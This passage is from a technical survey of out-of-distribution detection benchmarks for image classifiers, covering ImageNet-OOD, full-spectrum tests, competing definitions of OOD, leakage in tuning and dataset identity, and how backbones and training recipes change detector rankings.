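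The images come from a prototype industrial sorting machine. A vibrating conveyor separates the objects and feeds them down a chute, and a camera photographs each one in free fall against a blue background. The operators ran one class at a time and cleaned the machine between runs. They then filtered out dust, dark images and touching objects. They also trained classifiers on part of the data and manually checked suspicious-looking images in the rest. Each image shows a different physical object, and its label comes from the bag it was in.

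Krumpl and colleagues define four tasks, each with its own ID classes:

| Task | ID classes | Training images | Near-OOD classes | Near-OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almond | 7 | 9,400 | 380 | 190,000 |
| Wheat | 12 | 83,200 | 375 | 187,500 |
| Kernels | 29 | 365,300 | 358 | 179,000 |
| Food-grade | 324 | 291,600 | 63 | 31,500 |

All four tasks share a far-OOD set of 25,500 images of non-food objects. They also share an "extreme" set of 102,100 images from collections such as ImageNet and Places365, and 12,500 synthetic images.

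With 190,000 OOD images, the standard error of FPR@95 would be at most 0.11 points if the images were independent. But the near-OOD sets have 500 images per class, and a detector is likely to accept or reject images of the same class, such as one kind of rice, together. The precision therefore depends more on the number of classes than on the number of images.

"Near" also has a looser meaning here than on ImageNet. In each task, the ID and near-OOD classes total 387, the number of food classes, so the near-OOD set appears to be all the remaining food. For the wheat task, that includes rye and barley, which look very similar to wheat, but also pasta and sweets. A single near-OOD average combines hard cases with easy ones, so per-class results would be more informative.

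Krumpl and colleagues tested 22 post-hoc detectors and conclude that reliable detection remains unsolved even on the far and extreme sets. This makes it less likely that contaminated test sets explain all the failures on ImageNet. The results apply to small objects on a plain background, so a detector that does well on these images may not do well on photographs of cluttered scenes.

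## New classes versus changed appearance

A clean OOD set can still give misleading results if its photographs look different from ImageNet's. The surface close-ups in Textures and the plant photographs in iNaturalist differ from ImageNet's both in what they show (a semantic shift) and in how they look (a covariate shift). A high AUROC on such a set may reflect either difference. The distinction matters for finding unknown objects because a detector that mainly responds to framing or texture may miss an unknown object in an ordinary-looking photograph.

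### A test set with new classes and a familiar look

In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to isolate semantic shift. They took their images from ImageNet-21K because it was collected in the same way as ImageNet-1K, so photographs of new classes should look much like photographs of known ones. (This is a different team from the Yang and colleagues who built OpenOOD.)

Most of the work went into removing classes that overlapped with the 1,000 ID classes. The first rule dropped the ID classes themselves and everything above or below them in the WordNet tree. The second dropped every class under "organism", because the tree misses relations such as the one between "herbivore" and "cattle". The third removed classes that a network could treat as variants of known ones. For example, if the only known classes were "dog" and "vehicle", a network might learn to separate animals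 from vehicles. A cat would then be an unusual-looking animal, and it would be unclear whether it belonged to a new class.

This left 5,074 candidate classes, too many to compare with all 1,000 ID classes by eye. Yang and colleagues compared only the 13,831 pairs of classes that share a direct parent in the tree, and dropped candidates that people cannot reliably tell apart from an ID class, as with violas and violins. This shortcut relies on classes on distant branches rarely overlapping, but some do. In their own example, "aqualung" and "scuba diver" lie far apart in the tree but show the same scenes. After a final check for mislabelled images, the set had 31,807 images from 637 classes.

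Because of this care, ImageNet-OOD has no animal or plant classes, although about 400 of the 1,000 ID classes are animals. It therefore cannot test for errors such as accepting a fur seal as a sea lion.

### Most of the gain over softmax disappears

Yang and colleagues tested nine post-hoc detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over the networks. The last two columns use ID images from ImageNet-R (30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes) and ImageNet-Sketch (50,000 sketches of all 1,000 classes) instead of ordinary photographs.

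| Score | ImageNet against OpenImage-O | ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R against ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-Sketch against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 36.3 | 38.0 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 | 31.8 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 | 41.8 |
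| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 | 35.0 | 36.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 37.8 | 30.7 |
| Nearest neighbour | 76.0 | 59.3 | 36.9 | 26.3 |

ASH-B, which removes most of a network's feature activations before scoring, beats the softmax score by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but trails it by 0.3 points on ImageNet-OOD. ViM leads by 4.3 points on OpenImage-O but has no lead on ImageNet-OOD. Max-Cosine, the best detector on ImageNet-OOD, uses the angle between the features and each class's weights and leads by only 0.9 points.

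Even the small gain of the maximum logit does not come from recognising new classes better. AUROC splits into a part for correctly classified ID images and a part for misclassified ones. If the classifier's accuracy is $a$,

$$\text{AUROC} = a\,P(S_{\text{in}} > S_{\text{out}} \mid \text{right}) + (1-a)\,P(S_{\text{in}} > S_{\text{out}} \mid \text{wrong})$$

On correctly classified images, Yang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 86.9% for the softmax score and 86.3% for the maximum logit. On misclassified images, the AUROCs were 54.7% and 61.8%. If 76% of images are classified correctly, as is typical of a ResNet-50, the maximum logit loses 0.5 points of overall AUROC on the first group and gains 1.7 on the second. As the earlier example of the ambiguous dog suggested, it therefore helps by raising the scores of known objects that are hard to classify.

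The drop from 5.5 points to 0.9 does not by itself prove that the earlier gains came from covariate shift, because the two OOD sets differ in more than appearance. The classes in ImageNet-OOD may be closer to the ID classes, and detectors gain little over softmax on other near-OOD sets too.

### Reactions to appearance alone

Yang and colleagues addressed this by comparing images at equal visual distance from ImageNet. They split ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by the images' distance from the closest ImageNet photograph, which they measured with a separate network trained without labels on other photographs. At the same distance, the energy score was better at separating ordinary ImageNet images from renditions of known classes than from new classes, by about 9.5 AUROC points in a fitted linear model. ViM and ReAct, which cuts off unusually large activations, showed the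 same pattern. For the softmax score, the difference was not statistically significant.

In one example, a ResNet-50 correctly classified a photograph of an ostrich with almost 100% confidence, and still did so with 98% confidence after Yang and colleagues zoomed in. The zoomed image's softmax score remained higher than those of 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD images. ViM also scored the original above 99% of those images, but it scored the zoomed version above only 61.6%.

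The last two columns of the table give results for whole datasets. All 18 are below 50%, so a sketch or painting of a known object is more likely than not to score lower than a photograph of an unknown one. The newer scores do worse here than softmax.

The classifier gets many of those sketches wrong, so some readers may welcome their rejection. Yang and colleagues therefore also measured how often the detectors rejected correctly classified images. With the threshold set to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD, the softmax score rejected 18% of the correctly classified ordinary images and 41.9% of those in ImageNet-R. ViM rejected 22.2% and 68.8%. On ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet photographs with added blur, noise and other damage, the rates were 53.6% for softmax and 85.3% for ViM.

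They also ran detectors on ResNet-50s with random weights. These networks have learned no classes, so detectors should not be able to use them to separate ID from OOD images. Yet the detectors gave blurred images lower scores than ordinary ones and noisy images higher scores, so simple image statistics can change a detector's score without any learning. This effect cannot fully explain the results for trained networks, because untrained networks tended to give ImageNet-R higher scores than ordinary photographs, whereas trained networks give it lower scores.

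The untrained networks scored about chance on ImageNet-OOD, which suggests that its images do not differ obviously from ImageNet-1K images in sharpness or noise. This result is relevant to the earlier warning by Rozumnyi and colleagues about images from outside the ImageNet-1K pipeline, which they also apply to ImageNet-OOD. An untrained network is a weak test, so the images may still differ in subtler ways.

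### What later backbones change

Scores on ImageNet-OOD have risen a lot since 2023. In *ClusterMine*, Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues (2025) used a large version of CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions and can classify a photograph by comparing it with class names. A softmax score over those comparisons had an AUROC of 89.7%, ten points above the average for the convolutional networks. Their own method did best, at 91.5%. It groups the ID images by appearance and finds a name for each group in a large vocabulary.

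The gain over softmax is still only 1.9 points of AUROC, but FPR@95 fell from 47.4% to 38.3%, a drop that a user would notice. ClusterMine also uses the rest of the vocabulary as examples of what is not ID, which the softmax score does not use. On NINCO, its AUROC gain was 4.1 points.

EVA02-L, the strongest classifier that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested, had an AUROC of 96.2% on ImageNet-OOD with the best of 21 detectors. But its training included labelled images from ImageNet-21K, which is where ImageNet-OOD's supposedly new classes come from. The 2023 finding needs qualifying because newer detectors can now beat softmax on this set by a useful margin at some thresholds, but most of the progress in AUROC has come from the backbone.

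### Counting altered images as known

Zhang and colleagues count a blurry dog as ID, so they include covariate shift in their benchmark, in a setting they call full-spectrum detection. They leave the OOD sets of OpenOOD v1.5 unchanged and add three collections to the ID side: 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, spread evenly over 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths; all of ImageNet-R; and ImageNet-V2, a later collection of photographs of the same 1,000 classes.

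With a ResNet-50, the near-OOD AUROC of the softmax score falls from 76.0% in the standard test to 60.8% in the full-spectrum test, and its far-OOD AUROC falls from 85.2% to 72.3%. Most detectors lose more than ten points on near-OOD images. MOS, which trains the network with classes arranged in groups, has the smallest fall, from 72.9% to 66.2%, which moves it from below softmax to above it.

These averages hide how badly the altered images do. Ordinary photographs still make up 45,000 of the 95,000 ID images, or 47%. The near-OOD AUROC for the altered images alone must therefore be about

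$$\frac{0.608 - 0.474 \times 0.760}{0.526} \approx 0.47$$

The AUROC for altered images of known classes against near-OOD images is thus slightly below chance, which agrees with the 48.0% that Yang and colleagues found for ImageNet-R with other networks and another OOD set. The overall fall also depends on the mix of altered images, since 30,000 of the 50,000 come from ImageNet-R.

Zhang and colleagues argue that rejecting altered images wastes the classifier's ability to generalise, but their own accuracy figures weaken this argument. Accuracy falls from 76.2% on ordinary images to 54.4% on the full ID set, which implies only about 35% on the altered images. Rejecting an altered image at random would therefore prevent a wrong answer about twice as often as it would discard a right one.

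More varied training images improve detection. AugMix, which mixes several altered versions of each training photograph, raised the full-spectrum near-OOD AUROC of the softmax score by 2.4 points. It raised the AUROC of SHE, which compares an image's features with stored patterns for each class, from 61.2% to 69.7%, the best result in the study. SHE's far-OOD AUROC hardly changed with AugMix. Zhang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on top of DINOv2, a network trained without labels, and it beat a supervised network of the same size in both the standard and full-spectrum tests.

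Newer methods have not solved the problem. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) introduces another way of adjusting features, but under the full-spectrum protocol it only matches similar methods and trails a variant of ASH. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) reports a method that adapts to the test images as they arrive. With CLIP as the backbone, it beat the best earlier detector by 2.5 AUROC points on clean images and by 12.1 on heavily corrupted ones. The larger gain suggests that other CLIP detectors could still improve a lot on severely corrupted images, although the comparison favours a method that can learn from the test images.

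### Open-set recognition and the two shifts

Researchers in a neighbouring field, open-set recognition, also study how classifiers can detect unknown inputs. They usually train on some classes of a dataset and test on the rest, so the new classes look much like the old ones. OOD benchmarks usually take the unfamiliar images from a different dataset. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, tested methods from both fields on both kinds of benchmark. On small datasets, methods that did well on one kind of benchmark tended to do well on the other.

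They then separated the shifts on ImageNet. They treat both kinds of shift as something to detect, so in their tests a painted dog counts as OOD. These are AUROC figures, in percent, for a ResNet-50:

| Score | ImageNet-C (covariate) | ImageNet-R (covariate) | SSB-easy (semantic) | SSB-hard (semantic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 64.63 | 80.53 | 80.16 | 75.01 |
| Maximum logit | 67.92 | 86.71 | 80.28 | 75.05 |
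| Energy | 68.05 | 87.04 | 79.76 | 74.96 |

The maximum logit gains 3.3 and 6.2 points on changes of appearance and almost nothing on new classes. Contamination in the two SSB sets could hide a difference, but the result is nearly the same on ImageNet-OOD, which is clean.

Wang and colleagues recommend the maximum logit and energy scores. They attribute these scores' advantage to the length of the feature vector, which tends to be shorter for unfamiliar images and directly affects the logits. Yang and colleagues consider the scores' sensitivity to appearance a fault. The two groups report consistent measurements but disagree about whether a detector should flag a known class whose appearance has changed, such as a dog in a painting.

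The choice also affects how one interprets their result for Outlier Exposure, which trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes when shown example outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, it raised the average AUROC of the softmax score from 93.4% to 98.6%. On ImageNet, with Places scenes as the outliers and the maximum logit as the score, it lowered AUROC from 86.7% to 80.5% on ImageNet-R but raised it from 80.3% to 82.4% on SSB-easy. Someone interested only in new classes would consider both of these ImageNet changes improvements.

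The method failed more clearly elsewhere. It lowered AUROC for new classes of birds, cars and aircraft. When the outliers were general web photographs, it did worse than ordinary training on every test. Wang and colleagues found that detection got worse as the training outliers got further from the OOD test images. Outliers that resemble the test images are easy to find for CIFAR-10, but much harder for everything that might lie outside ImageNet.

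### Should a detector flag a sketched dog?

The studies above use three definitions of what a detector should reject. Under the label definition, a sketch or blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so the detector should accept it. Under the source definition, the detector should flag the image because it differs from the training photographs. Under the failure definition, the detector should flag the image only if the classifier mislabels it.

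| Image | Label definition | Source definition | Failure definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog, classified correctly | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Ordinary dog, misclassified | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Sketched dog, classified correctly | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| Sketched dog, misclassified | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| New class from another dataset | Reject | Reject | Reject |

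Standard ImageNet benchmarks contain mostly the first, second and last kinds of image, so they cannot distinguish the label definition from the source definition. Adding sketches and paintings to the test can change which of two detectors ranks higher. With ImageNet-R as ID and ImageNet-OOD as OOD, the softmax score outperforms the maximum logit by 7.6 points. When ImageNet-R itself is OOD, as in the tests by Wang and colleagues, the maximum logit does better by 6.2 points. When the detector has to separate correctly classified ImageNet-R images from misclassified ones and new classes, the softmax score again does better, by 7.2 points.

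The label definition suits someone looking for new classes to add to a classifier. If the detector sends unfamiliar images to a person for naming, blurred images of a known class, such as dogs, waste that person's time. The benchmark needs labels for what each image shows, and its ID set should include altered images of known classes. The labels stay the same for every classifier tested.

The source definition suits an operator who needs to know when earlier accuracy measurements no longer apply, for instance because a lens is dirty. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses this definition in one experiment, which treats ImageNet as ID and ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and a set of difficult natural photographs as OOD. The definition is also natural for a density model fitted to images alone, because without labels the model cannot separate important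 changes from harmless ones.

The ground truth is easy to record because each image's ID or OOD label comes from its dataset, but the border is arbitrary. Labelling strictly by dataset would make all of ImageNet-V2 OOD, even though it shows the same classes in ordinary photographs. It would also make the Denison barb ID, because that image comes from ImageNet's own validation set.

The failure definition suits anyone who acts on the predicted label, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier adopt it when they describe OOD detection as a way to flag confident wrong predictions. Under this definition, the ground truth depends on the classifier and changes after retraining. As an alternative to the risk-coverage metrics described earlier, Wang and colleagues propose a metric that counts accepted images that the classifier labels correctly and rejected OOD images that it would have got wrong. The metric's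 average over thresholds is 0.661 for softmax, 0.658 for the maximum logit and 0.655 for energy, so the logits don't show the large advantage they have on ImageNet-R.

Papers do not always keep to one definition of OOD. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) counts altered images of known classes as ID in one experiment and as "closed-set OOD" in another. Both choices can be reasonable, because some systems need more than one kind of warning. Wang and colleagues give the example of a car whose vision system has learned to recognise cars in daylight. The system should flag a bicycle as an unknown object and also flag nightfall, when it may recognise familiar objects less reliably. The driver cannot tell from a single low score which of the two has happened.

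## What a detector may see before the test

Most detectors have settings to choose, such as the number of neighbours in the nearest-neighbour score, and the easiest way to choose them is to try several values on OOD images. If those images come from the test sets, the resulting AUROC reflects tuning that won't be possible when the detector is in use.

### The rules in OpenOOD v1.5

Zhang and colleagues name several well-known early papers that chose their settings using the test images. The first version of OpenOOD had a related flaw, because some of its OOD training images came from the same classes as its OOD test images. A detector trained on them only had to recognise classes it had seen in training.

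Version 1.5 keeps training, tuning and test images apart. For ImageNet-1K, it leaves the 1.2 million training images unchanged, so that researchers can test any published network trained on them. It reserves 1,763 OOD images for tuning, in addition to the 5,000 ID images. The software tries each candidate setting on these tuning images, then runs the test with the setting that gave the highest AUROC on them.

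The 1,763 OOD images used for tuning come from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the five test sets, but they don't include any of the test images.

The ImageNet-1K benchmark does not let detectors train on OOD images, because Zhang and colleagues found it hard to collect any that did not overlap with the test sets. They allow it for CIFAR-100, where they trained Outlier Exposure on outliers from ImageNet classes that appear in no test set. Its near-OOD AUROC was 88.30%, eight points above the softmax score and the highest in the study. But separating the classes may not be enough to make the comparison fair, because one of the two near-OOD test sets is Tiny ImageNet, whose photographs come from the same collection as the outliers. On the far-OOD sets, which look quite different, Outlier Exposure reached 81.41%, lower than the nearest-neighbour score, which needs no outliers.

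The rules on backbones are looser. The main ImageNet results use one ResNet-50 with public weights, and further tests use two transformers. A method that changes training can use its developers' published weights or fine-tune the ResNet-50 for 30 epochs. Zhang and colleagues also tested CLIP and DINOv2, which were pretrained on large outside datasets, so the benchmark doesn't limit the data used to pretrain a backbone.

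### Early results, and how averaging changes them

On ImageNet-1K with the ResNet-50, ASH was the best post-hoc detector in the study. Its AUROC was 78.17% on near-OOD images, about 2 points above the softmax score, and 95.74% on far-OOD images, about 10.5 points above it. None of the methods that change the network's training exceeded 76.52% on near-OOD images or 92.18% on far-OOD images.

As with the six scores compared earlier, the detectors ranked differently on small datasets. On CIFAR-10, RotPred, which trains a network to predict an image's rotation as well as its class, reached 92.68% on near-OOD images, while ASH reached 75.27%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that no detector is best in every setting. The best near-OOD result on ImageNet-1K, 82.16%, came from combining ASH with AugMix training.

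OpenOOD reports near-OOD and far-OOD averages separately. Anyone who wants a single number has to combine them, and the method can decide which detector wins. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, reran several detectors on the same ResNet-50 and published an AUROC for each test set:

| Test set | Images | ViM | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 49,000 | 65.5 | 72.5 |
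| NINCO (near) | 5,878 | 78.6 | 80.4 |
| iNaturalist (far) | 10,000 | 89.6 | 91.2 |
| Textures (far) | 5,640 | 97.5 | 86.4 |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 17,632 | 90.5 | 89.1 |
| Average of the five sets | | **84.4** | 83.9 |
| Average of the near and far averages | | 82.3 | **82.7** |
| All images merged | | 76.2 | **79.4** |

ViM leads only if each dataset counts equally, which gives the three far-OOD sets 60% of the weight. Its lead comes mostly from Textures. If the near and far groups count equally, the far-OOD sets have 50% of the weight and the maximum logit leads. If all the images are pooled, SSB-hard alone has 56% of the weight and the maximum logit leads by three points.

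The near and far averages in OpenOOD v1.5 produce the same reversal between the first two methods. With two near-OOD sets and three far-OOD sets, the reversal occurs whenever a detector's deficit on near-OOD images is between 1 and 1.5 times its lead on far-OOD images. A paper that reports one average should therefore state the weights and give the result for each set.

### Testing on a familiar dataset or a new one

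Researchers who tune a detector on OOD images usually check it on other images from the same dataset. This check shows whether the detector has memorised individual images, but not whether it has learned to recognise unfamiliar images in general or only images from that dataset. Lee and Kang measured this difference.

They split the ID validation images and every OOD set into halves. In the usual protocol, they fitted a detector on one half of the ID images and one half of, say, Textures, then tested it on the remaining halves. In the held-out protocol, they fitted it on the same ID images and on halves of the other four OOD sets, without any images from Textures. The test images were the same in both cases. For a collection $T$ of OOD sets, they define the inflation as

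$$I = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\big(\text{AUROC}_{\text{usual}}(t) - \text{AUROC}_{\text{held-out}}(t)\big)$$

To judge whether fitting helps at all, they needed a strong detector with nothing to tune. They built one, VarRatio, from the Mahalanobis distances $d_c$ between an image's features, scaled to unit length, and each class mean. With the sign reversed so that higher means ID, it is

$$S_{\text{VarRatio}}(x) = \log \operatorname{Var}_c\, d_c(x) - \log \min_c\, d_c(x)$$

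A high score means that the image is close to one class mean and that its distances to the different classes vary a lot.

The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over 11 public ImageNet backbones and six CIFAR-100 architectures.

| What the detector fits on OOD images | ImageNet, usual | ImageNet, held-out | CIFAR-100, usual | CIFAR-100, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
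| One constant, chosen on OpenOOD's validation dataset | 89.40 | 89.41 | 80.74 | 80.73 |
| One constant, chosen on the test dataset's other half | 89.91 | 89.39 | 82.28 | 80.75 |
| Linear combination of 13 scores | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| Neural network on the same 13 scores | 93.37 | 89.84 | 87.62 | 79.77 |
| Linear function of all features | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |
| Neural network on all features | 99.08 | 91.41 | 94.21 | 74.54 |

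When the test dataset is new, a linear function of the features beats VarRatio by only 2.5 points on ImageNet OOD detection. Under the usual protocol, it leads by 9.8 points and the task seems almost solved. On CIFAR-100, the function shows a loss of 6.1 points when the test dataset is new, compared with a gain of 13.7 under the usual protocol.

The difference is even larger at a fixed threshold. On ImageNet, the linear function has an FPR@95 of 4.98% under the usual protocol and 35.32% under the held-out protocol. A developer who trusted the first figure would expect the detector to accept one OOD image in twenty as in-distribution, but it might accept one in three images of a new kind.

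The fit is probably recognising SSB-hard as a collection, since many of the images it rejects show known classes. Its average AUROC of 98.91% over five sets means that its AUROC on SSB-hard was at least 94.5%, even if the other four results were perfect. VarRatio averages only 76.4% there. The audit described earlier found that 41.6% of SSB-hard's images show ImageNet objects. If that figure is right, the fit must score those images below ordinary ImageNet photographs at least 87% of the time.

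### Why a bigger fit isn't the main cause

Lee and Kang trained networks of different sizes on the 13 scores to test whether inflation is ordinary overfitting, in which a model with too many parameters learns the noise in its training data. As the number of parameters rose from 13 to 540,000, inflation rose only from 1.9 to 3.6 points and the held-out AUROC stayed close to 90%.

The detector's inputs mattered more. Unlike the 13 scores, which include the distance to the nearest class and the energy score, the feature vector reveals which class an image resembles. A detector using the feature vector and fitted on iNaturalist plants could, for example, learn to reject anything close to the class "daisy", which would work on other plants from the same site but not on textures.

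To isolate this effect, Lee and Kang fitted linear detectors on an image's distances to all the class means. One version kept the distances in class order, and the other sorted the same distances by size, which hides the class each belongs to. On ImageNet, inflation was 8.3 points with the class order and 3.1 without it. On CIFAR-100 it was 16.8 and 6.8, and the version with class order had more inflation on all 17 networks.

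Greater inflation doesn't always make a detector worse on new data. On ImageNet, the version with class order still had the higher held-out AUROC, 90.1% against 88.9%, although the ranking reversed when Lee and Kang fixed the penalty on large weights instead of tuning it. On CIFAR-100, sorting the distances gave the better held-out result.

The constant chosen on OpenOOD's validation dataset shows no inflation, which supports the benchmark's tuning rule. But for four of the five ImageNet test sets, neither protocol uses the test dataset to choose this constant, so the result mainly shows that choosing it on OpenImage-O works as well as choosing it on several other datasets. It doesn't show that a researcher could safely tune many constants, or pick the best of 21 detectors, on the same validation images.

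### A length times an angle

Lee and Kang derive the expected loss for a linear score from the positions of the datasets in feature space. Let $\Delta_t$ be the vector from the mean of the ID features to the mean of OOD dataset $t$. The derivation assumes that ID and OOD features have the same covariance, and it measures lengths and angles using the inverse of that covariance matrix, as in the Mahalanobis distance.

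The best linear detector for dataset $t$ measures how far an image lies along $\Delta_t$. The distance between the average ID score and the average OOD score is then $\|\Delta_t\|$ standard deviations. Under the held-out protocol, the detector learns a different direction, $\bar\Delta$, which is the average displacement of the other datasets. Only the part of $\Delta_t$ that lies along $\bar\Delta$ helps it, so the distance shrinks to $\|\Delta_t\|\cos\theta_t$, where $\theta_t$ is the angle between the two vectors. The loss is

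$$\|\Delta_t\| - \|\Delta_t\|\cos\theta_t = \|\Delta_t\|\,(1-\cos\theta_t)$$

Suppose a dataset lies three standard deviations from the ID mean and scores are normally distributed. Fitting the detector on that dataset gives an AUROC of 98.3%. If the other datasets lie in nearly the same direction from the ID mean, with a cosine of 0.9, fitting on them instead lowers the AUROC only to 97.2%. With a cosine of 0.5, the held-out dataset's distance along the fitted direction halves, and the AUROC falls to 85.6%.

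This explains why hiding the class order helps. Two OOD datasets may resemble different classes but have similar patterns of near and far distances, so they lie in similar directions when the class order is hidden. With 13 inputs on ImageNet, the average cosine was 0.89 for the 13 scores and 0.40 for 13 random projections of the features. The projections had a shorter average displacement than the scores, 0.55 against 1.61. But multiplying average displacement by one minus the average cosine predicts a larger loss for the projections, 0.33 standard deviations against 0.18. The measured losses were 0.41 for the projections and 0.17 for the scores.

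Across 274 combinations of backbone and input, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured losses. Averaged over backbones, the measured loss ranged from three quarters to five thirds of the predicted loss. With the formula, the developer does not have to refit the detector for each held-out dataset, but does need images from several OOD datasets, because the angle cannot be measured from a single dataset.

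The inflation also depends on how many datasets a benchmark has. With class order visible, it was 13.7 points when fitting on one other ImageNet OOD set and 8.3 when fitting on four. It was still falling at four, so a more varied collection might reduce it further.

Lee and Kang fitted only linear functions and one type of neural network, on two benchmarks, and could not retrain the public ImageNet backbones to check for chance differences. Their term "dataset identity" also covers both a dataset's subjects, such as plants or textures, and its cameras, compression or framing. Holding out some classes within each dataset would help separate their effects. If a developer already knows what anomalies to expect, learning the subjects is useful and the usual protocol may be appropriate.

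### A known class labelled as unknown

Mistakes in preparing the data can also make a detector look worse than it is. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found such a mistake in a test on the Tobacco collection of scanned documents. The detector's AUROC for separating memos, the supposed OOD class, from other documents was 0.326, far below chance.

The network had trained on memos, and the detector's sample of normal data also contained them, so the detector was right to accept them. It scored memos as even more typical than the other documents, although a familiar class might be expected to give an AUROC of about 0.5.

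Balachandran deleted the memos, retrained the network with five random seeds and fitted the detector again. The AUROC rose to 0.911. When Balachandran instead kept the original network and used advertisements, which it had never seen, as the OOD class, the AUROC was 0.936.

Balachandran proposes a way to find such errors without retraining. An auditor trains a simple classifier to separate the supposed OOD class from the ID data. If the classifier succeeds almost perfectly but detectors fitted only on ID data have an AUROC below 0.65, the OOD class may be in the training data. This test caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases.

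The false alarm came from a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, a pair that is hard to separate even without a leak. A more reliable check is to remove the suspected class from the detector's ID sample and measure again. In the deliberate leaks, the best AUROC among the ordinary detectors was 0.25 to 0.78 with the class included and 0.81 to 1.00 after it was removed.

Balachandran also checked 24 standard pairs of image datasets and found no sign of this error. Only the same CIFAR pair triggered the test. The audit did not include ImageNet-scale benchmarks, but these usually avoid this error because they take their OOD images from other datasets. A backbone's pretraining data can still include the OOD classes.

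### Backbone, training recipe and pretraining

The choice of backbone can affect a result more than the choice of detector. Lee and Kang ran 11 detectors on the same 11 ImageNet backbones without fitting any detector on separate OOD data. Their AUROC figures are percentages averaged over the five OpenOOD test sets. They chose the constants for ReAct and ViM on the test sets, which gave those two detectors an advantage.

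| Detector | Average of 11 backbones | ResNet-50, first recipe | ResNet-50, second recipe | ConvNeXtV2-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 82.0 | 81.1 | 77.5 | 89.4 |
| Maximum logit | 80.8 | 83.9 | 73.2 | 90.3 |
| Energy | 75.8 | 83.6 | 52.5 | 90.4 |
| ReAct | 82.2 | 86.9 | 54.3 | 92.2 |
| ViM | 85.5 | 84.4 | 82.0 | 94.4 |
| Mahalanobis++ (unit-length features) | 87.3 | 84.9 | 87.6 | 94.5 |
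| VarRatio | 89.1 | 88.2 | 87.8 | 94.6 |

The two ResNet-50s differ only in their training recipes. Yet the energy score's AUROC falls from 83.6% with the first recipe to 52.5% with the second, close to chance, while Mahalanobis++ improves by 2.6 points. Among these seven detectors, ReAct ranks second, behind VarRatio, with the first recipe and sixth with the second.

VarRatio's advantage is that it keeps working when the backbone changes. It has the highest average and never falls below 81% on any of the 11 backbones. However, it is Lee and Kang's own score, and they did not test ASH. On the ResNet-50 with the first recipe, VarRatio's AUROCs are 76.9% for near-OOD images and 95.7% for far-OOD images. ASH, a 2023 detector, reaches 78.2% and 95.7% on that network in OpenOOD v1.5, so VarRatio does not improve on it there.

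ConvNeXtV2-B, a newer convolutional network, has the best figures. Even the softmax score on this network beats every detector the table lists for either ResNet-50. EVA02-L has higher results on some sets, but each is the best of 21 detectors for that set, so they are not comparable with a single detector's average.

Other researchers have also found that training recipes affect detection. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier summarise a study, *One model, many behaviors*, in which Krumpl and others tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with different recipes. No detector was best for every network. Average AUROC was lowest for networks trained to resist adversarial attacks. It rose with classification accuracy up to that of the original recipe, then fell slightly for recipes that gain accuracy by mixing training images together. A more accurate classifier therefore does not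 always lead to better detection.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict which detectors suit a network without using OOD images. They measured how tightly each class's training features cluster, how evenly the class means are spaced, and how well those means line up with the classifier's weights. A model fitted on one architecture (VGG-13) used these measurements to predict a shortlist of detectors for another (ResNet-18).

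They scored each shortlist by how far its best detector fell short of the best one available. This shortfall was 55% to 80% smaller than the shortfall from using the strongest single detector everywhere. The comparison favours the shortlist, because a shortlist may contain several detectors and a user would still have to choose among them. The method has also not yet been shown to work on ImageNet-1K.

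ConvNeXtV2-B has the same pretraining problem on SSB-hard as EVA02-L has on ImageNet-OOD. It also learned from ImageNet-21K, the source of SSB-hard's 980 OOD classes, so its training data may have included labelled photographs of them. This pretraining also gives it label information that a network trained only on ImageNet-1K lacks.

It is hard to tell how much this exposure helps. The table compares VarRatio's AUROC on two networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K with its AUROC on the closest networks in the study that were not.

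| Networks compared | SSB-hard | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, then ConvNeXtV2-B | 77.5 → 87.2 | 88.8 → 92.5 |
| Swin-B, then SwinV2-B | 77.9 → 80.4 | 87.2 → 92.1 |

If exposure to the OOD classes were the main benefit, the gain should be larger on SSB-hard than on Textures, which does not come from ImageNet-21K. It is larger for the ConvNeXt pair but not for the Swin pair. The newer networks also differ in architecture and training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of exposure. A direct test would pretrain the same network twice, once with the OOD classes and once without.

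These images still count as OOD under the label definition because the final classifier has no class for them. A good score on them shows that the detector can reject classes the backbone has already learned to recognise. It is weaker evidence that the detector can reject objects missing from both stages of training, such as a new product or a rare defect. Results on test classes that researchers have checked against the pretraining data are more useful for such objects, but this check is difficult when the backbone has learned from billions of web images.

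### What theory rules out

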